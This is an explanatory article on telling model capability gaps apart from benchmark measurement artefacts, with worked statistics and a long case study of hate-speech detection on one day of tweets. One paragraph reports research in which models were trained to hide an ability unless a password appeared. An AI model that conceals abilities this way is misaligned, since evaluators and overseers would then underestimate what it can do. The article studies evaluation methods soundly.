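# Where frontier language models still score badly, and how to tell a capability gap from a measurement artefact

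## What a low score can mean

Researchers compare language models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the replies. By late 2026, scores varied widely between fields. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof are correct.

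Models score much lower on some more ordinary tasks. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on representative samples of one day's tweets. The model caught a high share of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a large number of others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots on questions about the day's news in six languages. The chatbots answered 79.3% of the Hindi questions correctly when given five options. In a one-day check across all six languages, without the options, they answered about 70% correctly. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests replies to students who are upset, resistant or distracted. The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 55.8% of the open-ended items.

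This contrast is partly due to timing, since Suzgun and colleagues ran their main test in February, nine months before the proof. It is also partly due to how the answers are marked. Several independent programs checked Alpöge's proof, and two more confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis and nothing weaker. An incorrect proof would almost certainly fail those checks. A model's verdict on a tweet, by contrast, is marked by whether it agrees with human annotators, and Tonneau and colleagues note that annotators agree with one another only moderately at the boundary between hate and non-hate. A low mark may therefore reflect the model, the annotators or both.

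### How replies become a score

A benchmark consists of items. Each item sets the model a task and usually comes with a reference label, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. A scoring rule compares the reply with the label and gives a mark, most often 1 or 0, and the score is the average of the marks over all N items:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its items are grade-school word problems, and a reply is marked correct only if it exactly matches the reference label. Exact matching takes few resources and is consistent, and 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use it for at least some of their scoring. But it may reject a correct answer because of its format, such as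 "1,200 apples" when the label is "1200".

There is no single correct reply to a student who has just refused to go on, so *TutorCaseBench* needs more steps to score one. A language model first turned interventions that had worked in published case studies of real students into a checklist, with between two and three criteria on average. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and meeting one is enough for success. The same replies would have scored lower if they had to meet every criterion, and a sensible reply that takes an approach not documented in the case studies may earn nothing under either rule. Claude Opus 4.7's overall score of 55.8% also depends on the mix of items, because it succeeded on 67.0% of the 824 that asked for the tutor's next remark and 43.3% of the 736 that asked for a plan over several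 weeks.

Choices like these affect construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers study traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. A benchmark with low construct validity can support the wrong conclusion even if its labels are flawless and its scoring program is reliable. For example, a benchmark meant to measure tutoring might instead measure how closely a model's answers resemble a particular literature on tutoring.

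### Four sources of a low score

A low score may reflect a weakness in the model or a problem with the test. A capability gap is a shortfall that remains when the task is well posed, the labels are correct and the model is properly set up to attempt it. A measurement artefact is a part of the score that comes from the test's labels, format, scoring or choice of items rather than from what the model can do. These terms don't cover everything that can go wrong, so it helps to distinguish four cases.

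The model may be unable to do the task. Most people read a low score this way, and they are sometimes right. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous labels. The frontier models of the time still failed some elementary word problems, so bad labels could not explain every error.

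It is hard to establish that a model can't do something, because the result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, attempts and training an evaluator uses to get the model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents careful elicitation as a guard against underestimating models. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have many times drawn out abilities that a model already had, sometimes long after its release. For that paper's experiments, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator who lacked the password and relied on that result alone would have wrongly concluded that the ability was missing. A low score after one plain prompt is therefore only a lower bound on what a model can do.

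A model may also score low because it declines tasks it can do, since many benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer. The Alignment Forum post *when does capability elicitation bound risk* distinguishes skills from propensities, though its author admits to having no precise way of telling them apart. A model may give the same reply, "I can't help with that", because it is following its safety training or because it has no useful answer to give.

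A low score can also come from faulty marking. The reference label may be wrong, or careful people may defend different labels for the same item. Land (2026) describes in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* how new benchmarks silently copy the labels of older ones, errors included. The scoring program can also fail to parse a correct answer. Suzgun and colleagues classified 137 of the chatbots' 1,497 errors (9.2%) as cases where the chatbot found the right information but returned a malformed reply. Counting all of these as correct would have raised overall accuracy in the main test only from 88.1% to 89.2%. Whether such errors are purely artefacts depends on the use. A missing tag would matter to a company that feeds replies into other software, but not to someone reading them on a screen.

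Finally, the product around the model may fail. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news relies on a search system to find articles, and on hidden settings and filters. In the news test, 71.5% of the errors arose because the search returned either nothing useful or a related source with different details. When a chatbot did reach a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. These errors may not all be due to the search engine, because the model often writes the query and chooses among the results, as Suzgun and colleagues point out. The classification of errors is also uncertain, since the three models used as judges agreed unanimously in only 54.5% of cases.

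### A hundred items, three scores

In a made-up example of how these sources combine in one score, a benchmark has 100 items, 6 of which have a wrong reference label. The model gets no marks on those 6 because its replies don't match the wrong labels. On the other 94, it refuses 4 times and gives 2 right answers that the scoring program can't read. It gets 80 of the remaining 88 right and 8 wrong. The reported score is 80%, but two other figures can be calculated from the same replies.

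| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 / 100 | How often did the benchmark award a mark? |
| 87% | 82 / 94 | On items with a sound label, how often did the model give a right answer? |
| 91% | 82 / 90 | On those items, how often was the model right when it tried? |

The reported score is twenty marks short of full marks. Faults in the test account for eight of those, six from wrong labels and two from unreadable answers. Refusals account for another four. The remaining eight are wrong answers. Only these could indicate a capability gap, and a better prompt or a second attempt might correct some of them.

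For someone who wants to use the model, 87% is the figure that matters. A moderator whose request is refused still has an unclassified post, even if the model could have classified it. The 91% comes closer to describing ability, but the four refused items may have been harder than the rest. If the model had answered them, its score on the 94 sound items would have been between 87.2% (all four wrong) and 91.5% (all four right). Refusing hard items can also raise a model's score on the items it attempts. A model that attempted only the ten items easiest for it might reach 100%, so the score means little without the share of items attempted, here 90 of 94.

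Scores also vary by chance. If a model scores 80% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the same model could easily score 75% or 85% on another 100 similar items. Adding items reduces this error, but not the error from wrong labels if the same process produces the new items.

### Scores that are too high

Artefacts can raise scores as well as lower them. The best-known cause of inflated scores is contamination, in which the benchmark's items appear in a model's training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Suppose that 30 of the 94 sound items above were in the training data and that the model got all 30 right. It then got 52 of the other 64 right, which is 81%. Correcting the labels and the answer-reading had raised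 the score from 80% to 87%, so excluding the contaminated items reverses most of that gain. The 30 items may also have been easy, however, so 81% is not certain to be the fairer figure. Contamination can also raise a score through wrong labels. If the model had memorised all 6 of them, its reported score would have been 86%.

The choice of test items can inflate a model's score even if the model has memorised none of them. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

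Answer options also raise scores. For their one-day check, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 150 questions (one chatbot got only 100), both with five answer options and without any. Across the 850 pairs of answers, the chatbots scored 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which model graded the free answers. Random guessing explains only about 3 points of the difference, because a chatbot that knew 83.6% of the answers and guessed at the rest would score 86.9%. The other 13 or so points probably arise because the options indicate what to look for or let the chatbot rule some answers out.

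### Rare targets and human agreement

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, misleads badly when the thing to be found is rare. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) provides a small example. The researchers wanted to find hateful posts among the most reposted on the social network Bluesky, and compared verdicts from GPT-4o, by then an old model, with hand-assigned labels for 133 posts.

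| | Hateful by hand label | Not hateful by hand label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flagged it | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o did not flag it | 2 | 129 |

GPT-4o was right about 130 of the 133 posts, an accuracy of 97.7%. A program that never flagged anything would also have been right about 130. Evaluators therefore report two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, here 1 of 2, or 0.50. Recall is the share of deserving items that were flagged, here 1 of 3, or 0.33. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

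F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.40 and stays low whenever either part is low. With only three hateful posts in the set, one different verdict would change these numbers a lot, and the researchers themselves treat the result as a reason to keep a human check.

The same measures apply outside moderation. *SEFORA* (2026), a collection of student essays with instructors' comments, compares a model's feedback with the instructors'. The strongest GPT model reached a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. It missed nearly three quarters of the points the instructors raised, and most of the points it did raise were not among theirs. Some of those extra comments may have been good advice, but they still count as errors in the precision score, which again raises the question of construct validity.

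Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is in the material tested. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on the day they studied. At that rate, 100,000 tweets would include 290 hateful ones. A detector that catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 261 of them along with about 997 harmless tweets, for a precision of 21%. On a test set of 100,000 tweets, half of them hateful, the same detector would flag 45,000 hateful tweets and 500 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%.

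Rarity distorts comparisons between human annotators in the same way, since two people who almost always answer "not hateful" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share to expect if each rater kept to their own proportions of "yes" and "no" but handed them out at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For GPT-4o and the hand labels, p_o is 0.977 and p_e is 0.963, so kappa is 0.39. The program that never flags anything gets exactly 0.

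Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and also works with more than two raters, with missing labels and with graded scales:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels across the items. In the Bluesky example, D_o is about 2.3% and D_e is about 3.7%, and alpha is also 0.39.

A model's agreement with human labels is best judged against the human agreement level, which is how often careful people agree with one another on the same task. This level varies widely even within one project. Tonneau and colleagues report a three-rater kappa of 0.71 on whether a tweet contained adult content and 0.25 on whether it was a scam. A model that departs from the majority label on adult content has probably made a mistake, but departing from it on scams is weaker evidence of one, because the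 annotators often did so themselves.

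## How weak domains are found

A model can fail badly in one area and still have a high average. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are about tax forms, and a model gets 20% of these right and 90% of the rest. Its overall score is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20%, or 86.5%, which is only 3.5 points lower than if it did as well on tax forms as on everything else. On a benchmark of a few hundred items, two equally good models could differ by that much through chance.

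Real benchmarks hide differences of this kind. One example is MATH, a collection of competition problems. Zeng, Wang and colleagues found in *EvalTree* (2025) that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the MATH problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which MATH scores ranged from 27% to 74% by topic, with an average of 54%.

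Reporting a score for each topic can reveal weak domains, but fixed topics are often the wrong size. The score for a broad topic such as algebra can hide a weak subtopic, while a narrow topic may contain too few items for a reliable score. Labelling thousands of items by hand also takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

### Sorting items into a tree of skills

To build a capability tree, Zeng and colleagues first have a language model describe the skill that each item requires, leaving out the item's particular content. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A clustering program then splits the items into groups and keeps splitting those groups until every branch ends in a single item. Finally, a language model names each group by summarising the names of the groups below it.

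Every group in the tree now has its own accuracy, and a program searches from the top for groups that fall significantly below a threshold. It uses a binomial test, which gives the probability that a model whose true accuracy equals the threshold would do this badly by chance. With a threshold of 60%, that probability is 17% for a model that gets 4 out of 10 items right, but below 1% for one that gets 16 out of 40 right, which is the same accuracy. The program reports a group only if its larger subgroups also fall below the threshold. If a model is weak at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the program should therefore report abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

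A tree has many groups, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests, so some groups may look weak by chance. Two of their checks suggest that most of the weaknesses are not due to chance. On items not used to build the tree, models generally scored below the threshold in the areas identified as weak. The researchers also generated training problems for the weak areas of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Training on these problems raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same amount of general mathematics.

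The number of weaknesses found is a poor measure of how good a model is. When Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on five small models, it found the fewest weaknesses (4) in Gemma 2 2B, which had the lowest accuracy on MATH (5.3%). It found 71 in Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 42.7% of the problems. A model that fails almost everywhere probably has few areas that are much weaker than the rest.

A weak branch may not reflect a lack of ability. Zeng and colleagues built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. In a branch about sensitive communication, the small open models Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer a toxic reply to a refusal. GPT-4's low rank reflected a real pattern in the votes, but the researchers had to read the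 requests to see that it came from refusals.

### Scoring the concepts inside a model

Competency Gaps, a method that Bohacek and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, labels items by the activations they produce inside a model. Activations are the long list of numbers that a language model computes at each step. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as dates or loops in computer code. A language model names each feature based on the texts that activate it most. Bohacek and colleagues call these features concepts, and their dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 of them.

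The researchers run every benchmark item through the model and record how strongly each concept responds. They average the response over the length of the text, so that long items don't count for more. The benchmark's own scoring rule gives each item a mark s between 0 and 1. If a is the activation of a concept on an item, the model's score for that concept is

concept score = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_N s_N) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N).

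Here is a small example with three items:

| Item | Activation | Mark | Activation × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.5 |

The concept's score is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5, although the model got only one item in three right. That item counts for half because the concept was most active on it. If the model had got only item 3 right, the score would have been 0.2. To combine several benchmarks, the researchers average the concept's scores, weighting each benchmark equally.

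Bohacek and colleagues use the term "model gap" for a concept with a score close to zero. The term is looser than "capability gap", because it means only that the model scored badly where the concept was active. A benchmark gap is a concept that the benchmark hardly covers. The researchers find these gaps by dividing each concept's total activation on a benchmark by the average for all concepts, so 1 means average coverage and 0 means none. A benchmark gap is therefore not evidence that the model is good or bad at that concept.

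Benchmark gaps are the easier of the two to check. The method suggested that MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, lacked questions about the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed this. It also suggested that SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, neglects compilers and computer security, and none of the benchmark's twelve software projects is in either area. The ten benchmarks in the main analysis cover mathematics, logic, factual questions and social bias, but none tests hate speech detection, same-day news or tutoring, so a model could do well on all ten and still be poor at those tasks.

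Model gaps are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B's lowest-scoring concepts included cooking times, palindromes, the addition sign and politely rejecting inappropriate requests. These names describe what activates a feature, which may not be what the items test. Another low-scoring concept was adjusting image contrast, although the model handles only text. The concept had responded to image metadata, editing scripts and tutorials. A concept that is active mainly in a benchmark's hardest items will also score low, even if it is unrelated to the errors. Bohacek and colleagues leave a correction for this to future work.

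The method also produces very long lists of gaps. For Gemma 2 2B, whose dictionary has about 16,000 concepts, the researchers count more than 10,000 model gaps outside the categories of AutoDetect, an earlier tool for finding weaknesses. They also report that the method recovered all 43 of the gaps AutoDetect found, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the method labels most of the dictionary as gaps.

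A follow-up experiment can show whether a suspected weakness is real. Qwen3-4B scored low on a concept for foreign languages and names, so Bohacek and colleagues gave it a logic problem about two people, ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. It answered correctly eight times without names and three times with them. The researchers see this as direct evidence of a weakness with foreign names. But they used only one problem, and the difference could still be chance (p ≈ 0.07 on a two-sided exact test). They also report no runs with English names, so any names might have had the same effect.

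None of the five models in the study is a frontier model. All are small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The method normally needs access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models. Another model's activations may be enough, because analysing Llama's scores with Gemma's concepts gave similar themes, though the concepts didn't match one for one. An outsider could in principle analyse a frontier model this way, but the study doesn't test that.

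### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mostly by which models fail them and gives little weight to what the tasks are about. Saban collected results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. Each task has a row that records whether each model passed or failed it. If exactly the same models fail a mathematics problem and a science question, the two have the same row and tend to be grouped together. The clustering produced 25 groups, most of which mix tasks from several benchmarks.

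These groups can make it cheaper to profile a new model. Saban left out each model in turn, built the groups from the other 17, and tried to rank the missing model's weak areas from a small sample of tasks. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

With 50 tasks spread across the groups, τ was 0.81, so about 90% of pairs were in the right order, assuming no ties. It was 0.34 with 50 random tasks and 0.64 with 50 tasks balanced across the six benchmarks. With 100 tasks, spreading them across the groups no longer did better than balanced sampling (0.74 against 0.76).

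The method treats every recorded failure as real, but many look doubtful. All four recent models failed 836 tasks, and 809 of those came from two benchmarks. All four failed 453 of 500 tasks from MBPP, which asks for short Python programs, and 356 of 500 from MMLU. Yet on HumanEval, which also asks for Python functions, only 29 of 164 tasks were failed by any of the four. In a group of tasks about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% and the much older Llama-3 70B failed 7%. The older model's results came from a public leaderboard with its own scoring. A fault in Saban's marking of the newer models is a more likely explanation than a shared inability to answer exam questions. If so, some of the groups reflect marking errors.

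Saban identifies a probable fault of this kind in a second collection, of 363 conversations with five models. GPT-5.4 failed almost all of one group of 21 tasks, while the other four models failed none. Saban attributes this to the test set-up. Every model failed all 162 conversations in the largest group, which are mostly the longest ones. Long conversations may be that hard, or the tasks may be broken, and the failures alone don't show which.

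### What breakdowns by domain show

*AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models and kinds of work by running six models on 80 tasks collected from undergraduates in Shanghai. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run programs, edit files and search the web. Each task has its own scoring scheme out of 100, which may combine automatic checks with a model judge.

| Category | Tasks | Average of six models | Lowest to highest model |
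|---|---|---|---|
| Language and creativity | 7 | 76.9 | 64.4 to 83.7 |
| Machine learning and AI engineering | 17 | 69.5 | 60.4 to 74.1 |
| Software engineering | 17 | 69.1 | 65.9 to 75.0 |
| Research and analysis | 21 | 68.2 | 63.0 to 71.6 |
| Applied and domain-specific | 7 | 60.0 | 49.4 to 70.9 |
| Mathematical and scientific reasoning | 11 | 50.6 | 43.3 to 61.5 |

The category averages differ by up to 26.3 points, while the models' overall averages differ by only 8.8, from 71.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 63.1 for MiniMax M2.7. Lu and colleagues conclude that the kind of task matters more than the choice of model. But this result depends on the smaller categories. The three largest contain 55 of the 80 tasks, and their averages are within 1.3 points of each other. The averages of small categories also vary more by chance. Average task scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so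 a seven-task category has a standard error of about 6.6. The gap between language and scientific reasoning is about three times its own standard error and probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each model also had only one attempt per task.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Students submitted only problems that an AI agent had already failed or had needed a lot of help with. The low score for scientific reasoning partly reflects what they chose to submit, including national and international olympiad problems. All six models scored exactly 25 on a task about repairing a web application and exactly 70 on a task about merging models. Lu and colleagues treat the identical scores on the web application task as a sign of a systematic capability gap, but a check that no submission could pass would also produce identical scores.

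Another way to find weak domains is to ask users. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had 25 students report on their ordinary use of ChatGPT for two weeks. The students submitted 194 usable conversations, with notes on what they had wanted and how it had gone. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that the goal had not been met, which happened in 45 conversations, or about 23%.

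| Request | Reports | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 25 | 32.0% |
| Information and explanation | 78 | 26.9% |
| Writing and editing | 26 | 26.9% |
| Brainstorming | 13 | 15.4% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 11.8% |
| Planning and advice | 26 | 11.5% |

By topic, failures were most common in academic research (31.6% of 38 reports) and coursework (29.0% of 62). There were none in the 16 reports about careers and work. The samples are too small to support a ranking. The 95% interval runs from about 17% to 52% for coding and from about 3% to 36% for mathematics. The mathematics figure is also slightly inconsistent, since 11.8% is 2 out of 17, not 2 out of 16. The students chose which conversations to report, so failure rates in their everyday use may differ.

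User reports can reveal failures that a benchmark would miss. The most common kind in Ojewale and colleagues' study, with 15 cases, was a reply that misread what the student wanted. A clearly worded benchmark question gives a model little opportunity to make that mistake. Users also overlook errors that a benchmark would catch, and Ojewale and colleagues treat their 7 cases of false or invented information as a lower bound.

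### How quickly a list of weak domains dates

In October 2025, paid freelance work looked like one of the clearest weaknesses of AI agents. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

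In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on Mazeika and colleagues' test of freelance projects, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase may come from better tools and more computing effort, because the test lets developers choose how to set up their agents. The source of the gain hardly matters to someone deciding what to delegate. A list from late 2025 that described freelance projects as almost entirely beyond AI was badly wrong thirteen months later. The models in AcademiClaw, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are also no longer the latest, so its scores should not be used to judge current models.

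### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Some researchers expect one broad weakness to outlast these changes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The idea is plausible because developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can mark the answers. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this idea well.

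The domain breakdowns fit less well with the idea that models do worse where answers are harder to check. In AcademiClaw, the models did best on language and creativity, where the tasks include writing song lyrics and choreographing a dance, and worst on mathematical and scientific reasoning. A lenient model judge or the students' choice of hard olympiad problems could explain some of that gap. In the student reports, mathematics had a low failure rate, but so did planning and advice, where answers are open-ended. Coding had a higher failure rate than either, although running a program is often enough to show whether it works.

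Showing that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing requires measurements from more than one date, and of these sources only the Remote Labor Index provides them. Its projects are open-ended, and Mazeika and colleagues rejected detailed checklists because work could satisfy every point and still fall short of professional standards. Scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, so models have improved at open-ended work, but the gap could still have widened if performance on checkable tasks improved even faster. Percentages are also a poor way to compare the two, because a mathematics benchmark that starts at 95% can gain at most five points, even while the same models go on to prove theorems that no benchmark contains. A fair comparison would need the same models' results, at several dates, on checkable and open-ended tasks that are similarly difficult for people.

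## Detecting hate speech in an ordinary day of tweets

Hate speech is language that attacks people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or disability. It is a small share of what people post, so a random sample has to be very large to contain much of it. Researchers therefore usually test detectors on curated collections, in which hateful texts are far more common than on a real platform. Tonneau and colleagues instead had annotators label 540,000 tweets from a single day.

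### Sampling and labelling

The tweets come from a collection of all public tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, about 375 million. Tonneau and colleagues drew twelve samples from it, one for each of eight languages and one for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Each sample has 30,000 tweets chosen at random and another 15,000 chosen in proportion to the likes, replies and reposts they received in their first ten minutes. The detection results below come from the random tweets. The team's earlier dataset, *HateDay* (2024), had 20,000 random tweets per sample.

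Three trained annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. They used Twitter's hateful conduct policy of the time to identify hate, and counted a tweet as offensive if it was profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. The annotators discussed tweets that had received three different labels, and the lead author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful. Tonneau and colleagues describe no similar check on the tweets that nobody had labelled hateful. If all three annotators missed a hateful tweet, a detector that caught it would be marked wrong.

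In the eight language samples, 706 of the 240,000 random tweets were hateful, a base rate of 0.29%. A user who reads 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one about every two days.

### How the detectors did

Most of the detectors in the study are specialised classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples for this one task. They give each tweet a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a tweet counts as hateful. Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, along with Perspective, a widely used commercial service from Google. They also tested GPT-5.1, giving it a definition of hate speech and a list of typical forms, but no labelled examples, and telling it to answer with only a 1 or 0.

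No classifier combined high precision with high recall at any threshold, in any language. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only at very low precision. Tonneau and colleagues plot its results by language but don't give the numbers.

They score the classifiers by average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks tweets without fixing a threshold. It is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet when tweets are sorted from highest score to lowest. If the only two hateful tweets are in first and fourth place, the precision values are 1/1 and 2/4, so average precision is 0.75. A random order would give a value close to the base rate, so dividing by the base rate shows how much better than chance a detector ranks. The table does this for the best classifier in each language, which was always Perspective. The last column gives the annotators' chance-corrected agreement on the three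 classes.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Base rate | Average precision | Average precision / base rate | Annotators' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 | 51 | 0.51 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 | 87 | 0.36 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 | 32 | 0.43 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 | 49 | 0.62 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 | 57 | 0.42 |
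| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 | 200 | 0.38 |

Perspective ranked Turkish tweets only about four times better than chance. Turkish has the second-highest base rate of hate speech, which should make high precision easier, and its annotators agreed with one another more than those in any other language. Rarity and disputed labels can't easily explain the weak result, so it probably reflects a real capability gap in the classifiers available for Turkish. Portuguese had the rarest hate speech and low annotator agreement but the third-best average precision, although that figure rests on only 32 tweets.

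Tonneau and colleagues tested five open classifiers for English and five for German, but found only one for Turkish and none made for Kenya. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a test of language models on hate speech in different scripts, left out Perspective because it does not support Urdu.

### What rarity does to precision

Precision depends only on the recall r, the base rate b, and the false alarm rate f, which is the share of harmless tweets that the detector flags.

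precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Its results per 100,000 tweets depend on where the tweets come from:

| Material | Hateful tweets caught | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half hateful | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| French tweets (0.60%) | 540 | 1,988 | 21% |
| Average of eight languages (0.29%) | 261 | 1,994 | 12% |
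| Portuguese tweets (0.11%) | 99 | 1,998 | 5% |

The detector is equally good at telling hateful from harmless tweets in every row. Its precision is four times higher in French than in Portuguese only because a larger share of French tweets is hateful, so precision alone is a poor way to compare a model's ability across languages.

A test set in which half the tweets are hateful also hides the differences between detectors that matter most in use. The detector in the first section's example has the same recall and half the false alarm rate, but it is only one point more precise on such a test set, compared with nine points on ordinary tweets. To reach 90% precision on ordinary tweets with the same recall, a detector could wrongly flag only about one in 3,400 harmless tweets.

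Most curated benchmarks are too small to measure error rates that low. A detector that made no mistakes on 1,000 harmless texts could still have a false alarm rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate and with 90% recall, fewer than half of the tweets it flagged on an ordinary day would be hateful.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), a replication of the HateBench benchmark, allows the same calculation with a real model. It compared the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with human labels on the original HateBench texts, which language models wrote about 34 identity groups. About 46% of these texts are hateful. GPT-5-mini reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92, about as good as the best specialised detector in the original study. But it flagged 748 of the roughly 4,200 non-hateful texts, a false alarm rate of about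 18%. With that rate on ordinary tweets, its precision would be 1.5%.

The real figure would almost certainly be higher. Every HateBench text came from a prompt about an identity group, while most tweets are about something else and are easy to recognise as harmless. A false alarm rate from a curated set can't simply be applied to a platform, because the two differ in the kind of harmless material they contain as well as in how much hate they contain.

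Scores also depend on the kind of hateful material. Becker and colleagues ran eight of their detectors on the machine-written texts and on a collection of human-written posts. F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 on the machine-written texts and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the human-written posts. Some of that drop may come from a difference in the share of hateful posts between the two sets, because F1 varies with that share.

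### Ranking tweets for human review

A detector with poor precision can still save people a lot of reading. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of the classifiers' scores. Out of 100,000 tweets, reviewers who read only the 3,200 with the highest scores would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones. More than 95% of the tweets they read would not be hateful, but they would find hate about 16 times as often as they would by reading tweets at random.

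Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system of this kind in which reviewers start with tweets that are likely to be hateful and already popular. Prioritising popular tweets helps because engagement is uneven. Two thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all engagement with hateful tweets.

With three reviewers per tweet and 100 tweets an hour, preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in all eight languages would cost about 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would cost 16.6%. Preventing 80% of the engagement in English alone would cost 1.3%. These estimates assume that the reviewers recognise hate when they read it and act before more people see it. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total because detection is worst in those languages.

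### Offensive language, quotation and missing context

Tonneau and colleagues also read the false alarms among the tweets that the classifiers scored in the top 0.5%. Most common were offensive but not hateful tweets, which on average made up 38% of all tweets in that range and often outnumbered the hateful ones. An insult aimed at a referee or a former partner may contain the same swear words and anger as an attack on a religious group. They differ in their target, which a classifier that relies mainly on vocabulary will often miss.

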